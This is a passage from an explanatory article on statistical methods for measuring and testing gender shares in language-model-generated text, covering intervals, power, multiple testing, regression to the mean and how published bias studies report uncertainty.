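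The difference between the two references is harder to judge. For Llama 3.2 3B, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* reports a tau of 0.70 with the stereotype ratings and 0.64 with the labour data, a difference of three in every hundred pairs of occupations. If the 106 occupations are a sample, a standard approximation gives intervals of 0.63 to 0.76 and 0.56 to 0.71. The taus could still differ reliably even though these intervals overlap, because both use the same model ranking and tend to rise and fall together. A cluster bootstrap of both taus would give an interval for the difference. All ten models' rankings agree more closely with the ratings than with the labour data, but this is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because a chance feature of the shared occupation list or references could affect them all.

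Sampling error in the model's shares also weakens the correlation. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the shares × reliability of the reference)

where reliability is the proportion of the variance between occupations that is real and not error. If the true shares average 75% women with a standard deviation of 30 points, 75 texts per occupation give a reliability of 0.986, which hardly matters. Ten texts would give 0.90 and reduce the correlation by about 5%.

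Sampling error lowers Kendall's tau more when many occupations have shares close to 100%, as they do in these models. With 75 texts per occupation, two occupations with true shares of 96% and 98% women will appear in the right order in only 68% of studies, tie in 16%, and appear in the wrong order in 16%. A model with more such near-ties can have a lower tau just because its occupations are harder to tell apart.

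Noise in the model's shares lowers their correlation with both references, so it can't easily explain why one correlation is higher. Errors in a reference lower only the correlation with that reference. The ratings have an advantage here because Chen and colleagues took the finer job titles from the ratings study and matched them to labour categories afterwards. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share a single labour figure. If a tenth of the variance in the matched labour shares came from such mismatches, and the shares and references were normally distributed, a true tau of 0.70 would appear as 0.64. This drop of 0.06 is as large as the whole difference between the two correlations for Llama 3.2 3B. Repeating the comparison with only the titles that exactly match an official category would show how much of the difference remains.

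## Testing a claim that bias has been reduced

Suppose a developer trains a model further so that it writes about women programmers more often. Of the stories sampled, 9 of 30 are about women before this training (30%) and 15 of 30 after it (50%). Both shares have sampling error, and the difference between them has a larger sampling error than either share.

### One occupation before and after

As in the comparison with the workforce, the two variances add up, so

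standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the programmer, the standard error of the change is 12.4 points, so the 95% interval is 20 ± 24 points, or −4 to 44. The share of women may have more than doubled or not risen at all.

This is a Wald interval, and it has the usual trouble near 0 and 100%. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe builds on the two Wilson intervals instead. If these run from l₁ to u₁ before the change and from l₂ to u₂ after it, the ends are

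lower end = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) − √((p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)²)

upper end = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) + √((u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)²)

The result for the programmer is similar, at −5 to 41 points. The choice of interval matters more for the carpenter, if the number of women rises from 0 in 30 stories to 4 in 30. The Wald interval runs from 1 to 25 points, which suggests a real increase, but Newcombe's runs from −1 to 30 points and includes zero, so it doesn't settle whether there was one.

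A study's power is the probability that it will detect a change of a given size. With 30 texts a side and a true move from 30% to 50%, the power is only about 35%. The number of texts per side for 80% power is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 0.84 is the point that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. This gives 91 texts per side for a move from 30% to 50%, 354 for a move to 40%, and 1,374 for a move to 35%. Halving the change takes about four times as many texts.

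### The average over 40 occupations

Suppose the developer tests 40 occupations, and each moves from 30% to 50%. The standard error of the average change is 12.4/√40, or 2.0 points, so the average rise of 20 points has an interval of about ±4 points. That is strong evidence of an increase, even though 30 texts per side were too few to show one for programmers alone.

If each occupation were tested separately, only about 14 of the 40 would show a significant change, even though all of them had changed equally. A paper that reported "an improvement in 14 of 40 occupations" would badly understate how widespread the improvement was.

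The ±4-point interval applies to these 40 jobs. If the true change varies between jobs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for a claim about jobs in general is about ±6 points, which is still far narrower than the interval for a single job.

### Comparing the same jobs and prompts

Those intervals are based on paired differences. For each occupation and wording, the researcher subtracts the share before the change from the share after it, averages the differences within each occupation, and then averages over occupations. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 40 occupation averages divided by √40. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole occupations, keeping each occupation's texts from before and after the change together.

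Pairing each job with itself keeps the large differences between jobs out of the comparison. If the developer used one list of 40 jobs before the change and a different list afterwards, and the jobs' true shares had a standard deviation of 32 points, the interval for the average change would be about ±14 points. Generating more texts would hardly narrow it.

Readers often check instead whether the two separate intervals overlap. Take 30 women in 100 texts before a change and 45 in 100 after it. The Wilson intervals are 22–40% and 36–55%, which overlap. Yet the interval for the difference is 2 to 28 points, which excludes zero. The overlap check in effect adds the two half-widths, while the half-width of a difference between independent samples is

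√(h₁² + h₂²)

If two independent estimates each have a confidence interval of half-width h, the interval for their difference has a half-width of about 1.41h. The two separate intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are more than 2h apart. Intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether there is one. Checking for overlap is even less useful with paired data, because the separate intervals may include variation between jobs that cancels out in the difference.

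### Forty tests at once

Even if a change had no effect, 40 tests at the 5% level will produce two significant results on average, just as two of 40 intervals will miss the true value on average. A paper that highlights "significant improvements for architects and pharmacists" may be describing two results that are due to chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected proportion of false findings among the reported ones. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/40. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed.) The largest k that meets its threshold decides how many results count. Here are the eight smallest p-values from an invented study of 40 occupations:

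| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0038 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.0063 |
| 6 | 0.0200 | 0.0075 |
| 7 | 0.0300 | 0.0088 |
| 8 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |

All eight are below 0.05, but only four survive. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which holds every p-value to the first threshold, would keep two.

The correction does not make up for having too few texts. With 30 texts on each side of the comparison, the share for an occupation near the middle of the scale has to change by about 40 percentage points to meet the first threshold. If the claim is about the average across occupations, it is better to test that average once.

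### Retesting only the most skewed jobs

A developer with a limited budget may measure 40 occupations, work on only the ten with the highest shares of women, and then measure those ten again. Their shares will probably fall even if the work achieved nothing. Some of the ten had high shares because the model tends to write about women in those occupations, but others had them partly because the first 30 texts happened to include many women, which a new set of texts is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

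Suppose the true shares average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 30 texts per job, the ten highest observed shares will average about 72%. In fresh texts from the unchanged model, those ten jobs will average about 66%. The fall of five or six points would look like a modest reduction in bias.

Retesting all 40 jobs avoids the problem. So does using the first sample only to choose the ten jobs, then generating a new "before" sample for them.

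### Showing that no bias remains

After the change, the programmer's share was exactly 50%, but its Wilson interval runs from 33% to 67%. With few texts, a test can easily fail to find a difference from 50%. A claim that the bias is gone needs an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

The developer first picks a margin, such as 45% to 55%, and then tests whether the share is above 45% and whether it is below 55%, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. This requires at least 271 texts, even if the observed share is exactly 50%. A truly balanced model has an 80% chance of passing both tests with 857 texts, or with 215 if the margin is 40% to 60%.

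Averaging over occupations means the test needs fewer texts, but opposite stereotypes can cancel out in the average. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* reports a difference in representation of only about 2% between women and men, even without its mitigation method, and concludes that there was little room to improve. If the 600 stories per model and method were independent, that difference would have an interval of about ±8 points, and even a precise estimate of it could not rule out stereotyping.

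A bound on the average squared difference, corrected for sampling noise, covers both problems. If the model is perfectly balanced, a developer with 30 texts for each of 40 occupations could typically rule out a root-mean-square deviation from an even split of more than about 7 percentage points. A single occupation could still deviate by more than that.

### What further training did to OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues provide a before-and-after comparison with most of these safeguards. They tested OLMo 3 at four checkpoints, each trained from the one before:

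- **Base**: the model after its initial training on a large body of text.
- **SFT** (supervised fine-tuning): after training on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimization): after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- **RLVR** (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards): after training on tasks whose answers software can check.

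The prompts described a person with one of 15 occupations, with or without a university education, giving 30 profiles. Each checkpoint wrote 20 narratives per profile at each of four temperatures, for a total of 9,600 texts without a stated gender, or 2,400 per checkpoint.

They fitted a logistic regression, in which the log-odds that a text is about a woman are a sum of terms for the checkpoint, occupation, education and temperature. The standard errors allow for clustering by profile, and the p-values have a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. An odds ratio r relative to the base model turns a share p into

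rp / (1 − p + rp)

| Checkpoint | Odds ratio for a woman | 95% interval | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 20% | 70% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 24% | 73% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 26% | 76% |

An odds ratio of 3.14 corresponds to an increase of 16 points if the share of women starts at 10%, 26 points if it starts at 50%, and less than 7 points if it starts at 90%. It does not mean 3.14 times as many women.

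All three intervals lie well above 1, so the later checkpoints wrote about women more often than the base model did. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because two profiles with the same occupation probably respond alike and the analysis treats them as separate clusters. In the worst case, where they respond identically, there would be only 15 independent units and the intervals would start at about 1.5, 1.2 and 1.7, still above 1.

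The cause is less certain because the prompts differed. The other checkpoints received an instruction, but the base model cannot follow instructions, so its prompt was a first-person description that ended with the opening words of the narrative. A difference between the base model and the other checkpoints could therefore come from training, prompt wording or both.

Comparisons among the three later checkpoints avoid this problem because all three received the same prompt. Gadhia and colleagues describe the odds as rising monotonically from stage to stage. The estimates do rise, but if the true odds were the same at all three checkpoints, equally precise estimates would still fall in this order by chance one time in six. The intervals overlap, so they are compatible with a steady rise but don't establish one.

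The odds after RLVR are 3.14/2.31 = 1.36 times those after SFT. The two estimates aren't independent, because both use the same base model as the reference. Treating them as independent gives an interval of 0.84 to 2.21 for this ratio, but the correct interval is probably narrower. If the share of women in the base texts were low by chance, both odds ratios would be too high, and the error would cancel out when one is divided by the other. Refitting the regression with SFT as the reference would give the correct interval directly.

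The odds that a character was a woman varied far more between occupations than between checkpoints. Compared with artists, the odds ratios were 8.21 for secretaries, 7.40 for nurses, 0.14 for programmers, 0.016 for mechanics and 0.006 for carpenters. If the base model made half its artists women, these ratios would imply that 88% of its nurses and 0.6% of its carpenters were women. After RLVR, the shares would be 96% and 1.9%, so the gap would grow from 87 to 94 percentage points.

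Gadhia and colleagues conclude that later training raised the share of women across occupations while the stereotypes persisted. The regression alone cannot prove this, because it has no terms that let the effect of training differ between occupations. The shares for individual occupations do support it, because women were still least likely to appear in the male-dominated jobs. The gap between the model's shares and the workforce's also widened at each stage.

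Each increase of one standard deviation in temperature (about 0.29) multiplied the odds of a woman by 0.71. If that holds over the whole range, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raises the odds about 2.6-fold, roughly as much as the later training did. A developer who tested the old model at one temperature and the new one at another could therefore find an apparent effect of training that came entirely from the change in temperature.

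The training data did not explain the shift. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than their male counterparts in the SFT data, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

Gadhia and colleagues also generated 9,600 narratives with a stated gender, to see whether training changed how the model wrote about women and men. Texts about men became more varied in content at every later stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Texts about women became more varied by 0.27 standard deviations after SFT, but the increase was not significant after DPO or RLVR.

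After DPO, regard (how favourably a text portrays someone) fell less for women than for men. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations with a stated gender, which was significant, and 0.20 when the model chose the gender, which was not. A significant result in only one setting doesn't show that the effect depends on stating the gender. That requires a direct test of the difference between the two settings, and a joint test over all three stages found no significant difference (p = 0.97).

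### Training a model towards an even split

Gadhia and colleagues observed a side effect of ordinary training, but other researchers have trained models specifically to balance women and men. An early example is *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020), which started with a small GPT-2 that the researchers had trained to write Wikipedia-style biographies. Only 7.4% of that model's biographies counted as female, and the target was 50%.

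Their method looks for the distribution of texts that meets the target and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. If a(x) is the original probability of text x, and φ(x) is 1 for a text about a woman and 0 otherwise, the solution is proportional to

a(x) × exp(λφ(x))

Raising the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50% requires a λ of about 2.5, which makes each biography of a woman about 12.5 times as likely relative to the others. This formula describes the ideal distribution but gives no easy way to draw texts from it, so they trained a model to approximate it. That model reached 36.7% (35.6% in another passage of the paper).

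The paper gives no interval for these shares. The baseline comes from 20,480 texts, so its sampling error is below half a percentage point. If the final share comes from 2,048 texts, the batch size in the periodic checks, its interval is 35% to 39% and the increase is 29 ± 2 points. Sampling error is therefore too small to change the conclusions that the share rose and that it missed the target. The paper gives only one result for this target, so we don't know how much another training run would have differed.

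The labelling rule is a bigger worry. It uses the percentage of female pronouns among all pronouns in the text, and the texts were only 40 tokens long, so many may have had no pronoun. If such texts counted as not female, 7.4% is women's share of all texts, not of those with a recognisable gender. If 40% of the texts had pronouns, for instance, women's share of the texts with a recognisable gender would be 18.5%, close to their share of English Wikipedia biographies. Some of the increase could then come from the trained model using pronouns earlier or more often.

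They also aimed for biographies that were all about scientists, half of them women, and reached 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) later reported 69.0% and 27.3% for the model they had trained. With 2,048 texts in each evaluation, sampling error would explain a difference of about 3 points in the share of scientists, but the two figures differ by almost 6, so the evaluations probably differed in some setting. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use new measurements of both versions, not a "before" figure from an older paper.

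The later paper got much closer to the target by generating about 1,000 drafts for every text it kept. It reached 49.5% women and 99.8% scientists.

More recently, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, used occupation prompts with a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. They fine-tuned it to balance the gender of characters in children's stories. Before fine-tuning, the lawyer was a woman in only 18% of the model's stories about lawyers, whereas women make up 41% of US attorneys. Even if the 18% came from just 100 stories, its confidence interval would be 12% to 27%, which excludes 41%.

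They scored each story −1 for a male character, 1 for a female one and 0 for an ambiguous one, and aimed for an average of zero in every profession. Asking the model to choose women and men with equal probability reduced the imbalance but left much of it. Their training penalised the squared distance of each profession's average from zero and the model's distance from the original. The estimate of the squared distance subtracts the part due to sampling noise, so that the training doesn't correct for chance imbalances.

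Their results average the absolute differences over professions, with five replicates per model. This score is biased upward, by about 0.08 for a balanced model with 100 stories per profession, so with equally large samples before and after, the improvement looks smaller than it is. One version of their method cut the imbalance to less than a third of the baseline's, though it moved further from the original model. Another version improved slightly but significantly on the method of Khalifa and colleagues. With five replicates per model, a difference is significant in a t-test only if the averages are at least about 1.5 standard deviations apart.

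Smith and colleagues also tested six professions that they had left out of the training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. These results are evidence about the four professions that improved, but four out of six is weak evidence that the balance carries over to other professions. The Wilson interval for the share that improve is 30% to 90%, and if each profession were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least four of six would improve about a third of the time.

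### When one score improves and another gets worse

Developers can also add an instruction to the prompt without changing the model. In the OccuGender study, Chen and colleagues tested six such instructions on ten models, using five of their direct questions and five of the templates that lead up to a pronoun. They published the average shares for the female-dominated and male-dominated jobs.

The next table shows some of their results. The shares of women exclude the "diverse" answers ("they" and non-binary), and the scores are recalculated from the group averages. A positive skew means more men.

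| Model and instruction | Women in female-dominated jobs | Women in male-dominated jobs | Diverse | Skew | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, none | 91% | 5% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Same, "all genders equally represented" | 94% | 56% | 16% | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| Same, "use pronouns of all genders" | 89% | 93% | 89% | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, none | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.80 |
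| Same, "a world with no bias" | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.15 |

(The Mistral rows use the templates that lead up to a pronoun, and the Gemma rows use the direct questions.)

Without an instruction, Mistral had almost no overall skew, because the excess of women in female-dominated jobs offset the excess of men in male-dominated ones. Telling it to assume equal representation brought the male-dominated jobs close to an even split but left the female-dominated ones almost entirely female. The stereotype score fell by more than half, but the overall share of women rose from about 50% to 75%. With Gemma, asking for a world without gender bias lowered the stereotype score because the model then made nearly everyone a man.

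The instruction to use pronouns of all genders produced "they" or another diverse answer in 89% of cases. Whether this is a success depends on the aim, and Chen and colleagues deliberately leave the ideal open. They note that a model should predict women and men equally often if the aim is balance, and should give neutral answers if the aim is to avoid assumptions about gender. The instruction failed to achieve balance, since about 91% of the few gendered answers were female, but it worked very well for avoiding assumptions.

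Like the other OccuGender results, these shares have no sampling error from texts. Chen and colleagues give no intervals, and say that performance can vary strongly across prompts. Calculating an interval that covers other prompts would require the change in share for each template. If those changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, five templates would give an interval of about ±19 points. An interval that wide would exclude zero for Mistral's rise from 5% to 56% women in male-dominated jobs, but not for its shift from 91% to 94% in female-dominated jobs. Six instructions and ten models make 60 combinations, so anyone who picks the best one should test it again on new templates.

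The effect of a change also depends on the model's starting point. The ten models in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* already wrote about a larger share of women than the workforce has, and the paper suggests that deliberate mitigation may be the cause. Adding more women carpenters to such a model's texts would make it less stereotyped but move its overall share of women further from the workforce's.

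A developer who computes several scores after generating the texts can nearly always find one that improved. To prevent this, the developer should write down the target, score, list of jobs, prompts, labelling rule and temperature before generating the first text. For example, instructing Mistral to assume equal representation lowered its stereotype score but moved the numbers of women and men further from equal, so a developer could claim success only if the target announced beforehand was a lower stereotype score.

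## What published studies report and what they leave out

Writing down the target in advance helps only if the paper gives readers enough detail to check the result. They need at least the number of texts, the prompts, the labelling rule and some measure of uncertainty. Reviews of language model research suggest that most papers leave out the measure of uncertainty, but they don't show how often studies of gender shares do so.

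### Three reviews of the literature

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched the titles and abstracts for keywords, and used a language model to screen the matches. Then 29 experts read the papers that remained. Only about 71 of the 445 papers (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

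The figure combines intervals with tests, so it doesn't show how many papers gave an interval. It also covers benchmarks on every subject, from reasoning to code. The review excluded papers that only apply an existing benchmark and benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A second expert read 46 of the papers, and agreement over the whole questionnaire was 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

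*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2025) provides a larger but cruder count. It covers more than 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024 that cite the GPT-3 or GPT-4 papers, and GPT-4o labelled their contents. Of these papers, 57% claimed state-of-the-art results, and only about a quarter of those included statistical tests. Tests were more common in papers without such a claim.

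De Wynter checked GPT-4o's labels for statistical tests by hand on 100 papers and found 89% of them correct. If the same error rate holds for the papers that claimed state-of-the-art results, the true share with statistical tests could be anywhere from 14% (if every error was a false alarm) to 36% (if every error was an overlooked test), rather than the 25% GPT-4o's labels gave. The true share is more likely to be above 25% than below it, because GPT-4o tended to overlook relevant passages.

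The instructions to GPT-4o gave Pearson correlation and Welch's t-test as examples of tests, so a paper that correlates gender shares with labour statistics could count as having a test even if it gives no interval for any share. A paper with a Wilson interval for every occupation but no test might not count.

De Wynter also looked at whether conference rules change what papers contain. The main language processing conferences have required a limitations section since 2022. The number of papers with such a section rose by 40% between 2021 and 2022, and their share then stayed steady. Statistical tests became less common between 2023 and 2024. The contrast suggests that authors respond to a firm requirement, but De Wynter did not separate papers by conference, so the rise could have other causes. De Wynter recommends including a question about tests in reviewers' checklists without making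 tests compulsory, because not every paper needs them.

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) is the review closest to the topic of gender shares. It covers 189 papers on bias that four conferences and organisations published over ten years. Gender was a subject in 151 of them (79.9%), and 37 (19.6%) dealt with gender and occupation. In 155 papers (82%), the researchers did not define "bias" beyond a mathematical or technical measure. Only 20 (10.6%) included recommendations for using the findings in real systems.

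These counts cover definitions, groups of people and practical use, but not intervals or tests. The review also wasn't limited to generated text. Still, checking the 37 papers on gender and occupation would be a manageable way to find out how many report intervals.

### What studies of gender and occupation report

The table compares five studies as examples of reporting practice. They are not a random sample of the literature, so they can't be used to estimate how common each practice is.

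| Study | Texts per occupation | Wordings | Labelling rule | Interval or test | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | None, reads probabilities | 3 | List of gendered words | None | – |
| OccuGender, test of six instructions | None, reads probabilities | 10 | List of possible continuations | None | – |
| Lum and colleagues | 30 or 64 per task | 1 per task, 10 in a separate check | Majority of pronouns | 95% intervals for three scores | New texts for the same jobs and wording |
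| Mickel and colleagues | 100 per prompt | 1 for personas, 1 for biographies | Pronouns and titles | Standard errors for each share | New texts from the same prompt |
| Gadhia and colleagues | 160 per checkpoint | 1, with another for the base model | A second language model | 95% intervals for odds ratios, corrected p-values | New texts and new profiles |

All three studies that sampled texts report some uncertainty, but none of their intervals accounts for changes in wording. The intervals are also often for a different number than the one readers are likely to quote. Lum and colleagues give them for averages over 40 jobs, and Gadhia and colleagues for odds ratios, so neither set shows how precisely the study measured the share of women among the model's carpenters, for example. Mickel and colleagues give a standard error for each occupation, but these errors are far too small for 100 texts.

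*More Women, Same Stereotypes* summarises its results with rank correlations, average deviations from a reference share and counts of lopsided jobs, but it omits confidence intervals. Because every job has 75 stories, readers who know a job's share can calculate its Wilson interval. For a share of 40% women, the interval runs from 30% to 51%.

Other summaries discard the information needed for this. For example, *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* reports the percentage of occupational groups with more women than men.

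### Why intervals are often missing

Most papers don't have to explain why they leave out intervals, so the reasons are partly guesswork. One possible reason is the number of results, since ten models and 106 occupations produce 1,060 shares, and the two ends of each interval would add 2,120 numbers. Researchers can put all the intervals in a chart or an online table and print only those for the main scores.

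Cost is a weaker reason for leaving out confidence intervals. Extra wordings, repeated runs and newly trained models all cost money, but calculating an interval for existing texts costs almost nothing because it needs only the counts of women and men.

Researchers may also leave out the confidence interval because the textbook formula fails when nearly every text is about the same gender. A Wilson interval works in that case.

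An interval for "prompts in general" is harder to define, because nobody has a list of all the ways people might ask for a story about a lawyer. Occupations are somewhat easier. Gadhia and colleagues started from a published list of 284 job titles and narrowed it using an international job classification, labour statistics and a trial of the model, so readers can see where their 15 jobs came from. Such care is unusual in benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available datasets and another 27.0% did so in part, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. Even when the population is undefined, a study should still report an interval for new texts from the same prompts and state exactly what it covers.

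Researchers may also believe that a model with fixed output needs no interval. If they submit to NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, they have to explain themselves in a checklist. The seventh question is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, researchers should answer "yes" only if they report error bars, confidence intervals or tests at least for the experiments that support the main claims.

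Under the guidelines, authors should also explain how they calculated the error bars and what they assumed, such as normally distributed errors. They can use error bars of one standard deviation or standard error if they say so in the paper. For lopsided data, they should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. Authors can still answer "no" if they give a reason.

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) adjust a language model's internal representations to make its results fairer across groups. One of their tests predicts people's occupations from short biographies, so it does not measure gender shares. They said they answered "no" because the model's output and GPT-4o's evaluation of it were deterministic, and because limited computing power allowed only a few rounds of generation in the first experiment.

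Deterministic output removes only one source of uncertainty. The model would give the same result if run again on the same biographies, but a different result on another set. The researchers could have estimated that variation by resampling the biographies they already had, without running the model again. The same applies to gender shares measured at temperature zero. Limited computing power reasonably explains having too few repetitions, but not leaving out this calculation. Their answer is still useful because readers learn from it which information is missing and why.

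### Redrawing the test items

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, show how resampling items works when a study has many answers but few independent items. Each item offers a stereotyped, a counter-stereotyped and an unrelated option, and the model must choose the one that "most people would consider typical". The researchers placed every item in 360 contexts, combining 12 countries, five years, three styles of conversation and two kinds of observer. They ran all the contexts on 50 items with six models at three temperatures.

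Basu and Chakraborty collected 18,000 answers per model at each temperature, using 50 items in different contexts. Answers to the same item tend to resemble each other across contexts. If a model chooses the stereotyped option 70% of the time, treating all the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the model always answered a given item the same way, the standard error would be about 6.5 points, because there would be only 50 independent answers. Basu and Chakraborty therefore bootstrap over the items, keeping all the answers to an item together.

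To test whether context matters, the researchers calculate the difference between two contexts, such as gossip and a direct statement, for each item. If context had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so they randomly reverse the signs many times and check how often the average difference is as large as the one they observed. They do this for three comparisons and two types of item, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the six tests for each model.

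After correction, five of the six models chose stereotypes significantly more often in the gossip context, by 3 to 7 points. Four chose them significantly more often when the scene was set in 1990 instead of 2030, by 5 to 9 points. The other two also chose more stereotypes for 1990, but with only 50 items the increase could be due to chance. In a larger experiment with 4,229 items and fewer contexts, all five open models chose more stereotypes for 1990.

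The main table of comparisons marks significant results with asterisks but omits the intervals, so readers can't see how large the effects might be. The study also doesn't measure a gender share. A model may identify what most people consider typical without following the stereotype in its own stories, a limitation Basu and Chakraborty accept. The statistical method is easy to apply to gender shares, though, with occupations in place of items.

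### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues, whose audit reached opposite verdicts with stories and memos, propose a standard report called a Fairness Card. It would accompany a new model, a product built on one, or a paper that claims to have improved fairness. The card has eight required parts:

1. **Model and system:** the version, the date of the training data, how users reach the model, and known differences between the underlying model and the product.
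2. **Intended use:** the expected users, high-risk settings and uses that the evaluation does not cover.
3. **Harms:** the kinds of harm the evaluation considers, and whose perspective defines them.
4. **Groups:** the characteristics and combinations of characteristics it covers, and how the researchers identify them.
5. **Evaluation protocol:** the prompts and paraphrases, comparisons that change only a person's group, random seeds, texts per prompt, sampling settings and treatment of refusals.
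6. **Metrics and decision rules:** the scores, the software or instructions for labelling, and thresholds that the researchers justified or registered in advance.
7. **Mitigations and trade-offs:** what the developer did to reduce bias, and any harm to other aspects of performance.
8. **Monitoring:** how the developer will track fairness after release and update the card.

For a gender share, the fourth, fifth and sixth parts of the card would supply most of the columns in the table of studies, but no part explicitly requires a confidence interval. The paper recommends uncertainty intervals elsewhere, but in its shorter card for academic work, researchers can report either a measure of uncertainty or the result for the worst-affected group.

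In the card for their own audit, Vladimirova and colleagues applied a 5% limit for texts with stereotype words. They flagged job applications, which had a highest rate of 6.5%, but not memos, which had 4.0%. If the 200 texts behind each rate are independent, the Wilson interval for job applications is 3.8% to 10.8%. Both this interval and the one for memos include 5%, so the different decisions could be due to chance.

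The detailed tables let readers find errors. The appendix text gives 6.5%, for Muslim women, as the highest rate in the memos, but the table gives 1.0% for that group and 4.0% as the highest rate. The table's figure for Muslim women fits their overall rate of 5.3%, so the mistake is probably in the text. If 6.5% were right, the memos would also have exceeded the limit.

Vladimirova and colleagues say a special reporting standard for fairness would be less urgent if large studies showed that conclusions stay the same across varied prompts and sampling settings, that refusals don't systematically affect some groups more than others, and that reasonable alternative labelling methods produce consistent rankings of models. For gender shares, a researcher could test the first and third conditions by having several models write about the same occupations in several writing tasks and applying two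 labelling rules to every text.

They also answer five objections. One is that bias comes from training data and deployment decisions, so reports on evaluation address the wrong problem. They reply that without a clear protocol, nobody can tell whether better data reduced the bias or the researchers used different prompts. This is convincing when someone claims to have reduced bias, although a report does not reduce bias by itself.

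Another objection is that companies will fill in the card as a formality and use it to make questionable measurements look objective. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises what researchers disclose without imposing one definition of fairness. They concede that researchers could choose prompts that give flattering results. A completed card would not reveal how many other prompts they had tried, so a plan registered before the evaluation would protect better against this.

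Local organisations and users need comparable evidence even if, as some critics argue, fairness depends on the situation and they should decide for themselves what they want. A school that wants equal numbers of women and men in its reading exercises, for example, needs to know which jobs and prompts a developer tested.

Vladimirova and colleagues doubt that general improvements in alignment and safety will remove unfair behaviour as well, though others expect this. Their reason is that alignment and safety training usually aims at average preferences or compliance with rules, and a better average can hide a worse result for one group. Stricter safety rules can also lead a model to refuse requests about some groups more often. These are reasons to measure fairness separately, but they don't prove that better alignment fails to improve it.

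The last objection is that all evaluations depend on prompts and settings, so fairness needs no special card. Vladimirova and colleagues partly agree, but say the problem is worse for fairness because small changes can make groups that seemed equal look different. Most of the card would be just as useful for other evaluations, and only the parts on groups and harms are specific to fairness.

### What developers publish

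Vladimirova and colleagues also looked at model developers' reports and found the evidence on bias hard to compare. Mistral's Mixtral report gives results from BBQ, the question-answering test, and BOLD, a set of openings for models to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5 report mentions BBQ. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro concentrates on safety and review processes, and Meta's Llama 3 report focuses on efforts to reduce safety risks. The report on DeepSeek's third model has little or no explicit discussion of bias.

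Developers used BBQ for earlier models too. According to the 2024 version of Lum and colleagues' paper, Google used it for PaLM 2, and Anthropic used it for Claude and noted an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. But a better BBQ score doesn't show whether a model writes about more women carpenters, and even a precise confidence interval for that score would not be an interval for a gender share.

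The reports that Vladimirova and colleagues discuss date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show what developers publish about their newest models. A developer could report gender shares briefly and put the counts for each occupation in an appendix.

### A results paragraph for a study of 40 occupations

The paragraph below describes an invented study. It gives two intervals for the average share of women, one for the jobs and prompts in the study and one for similar jobs and prompts.

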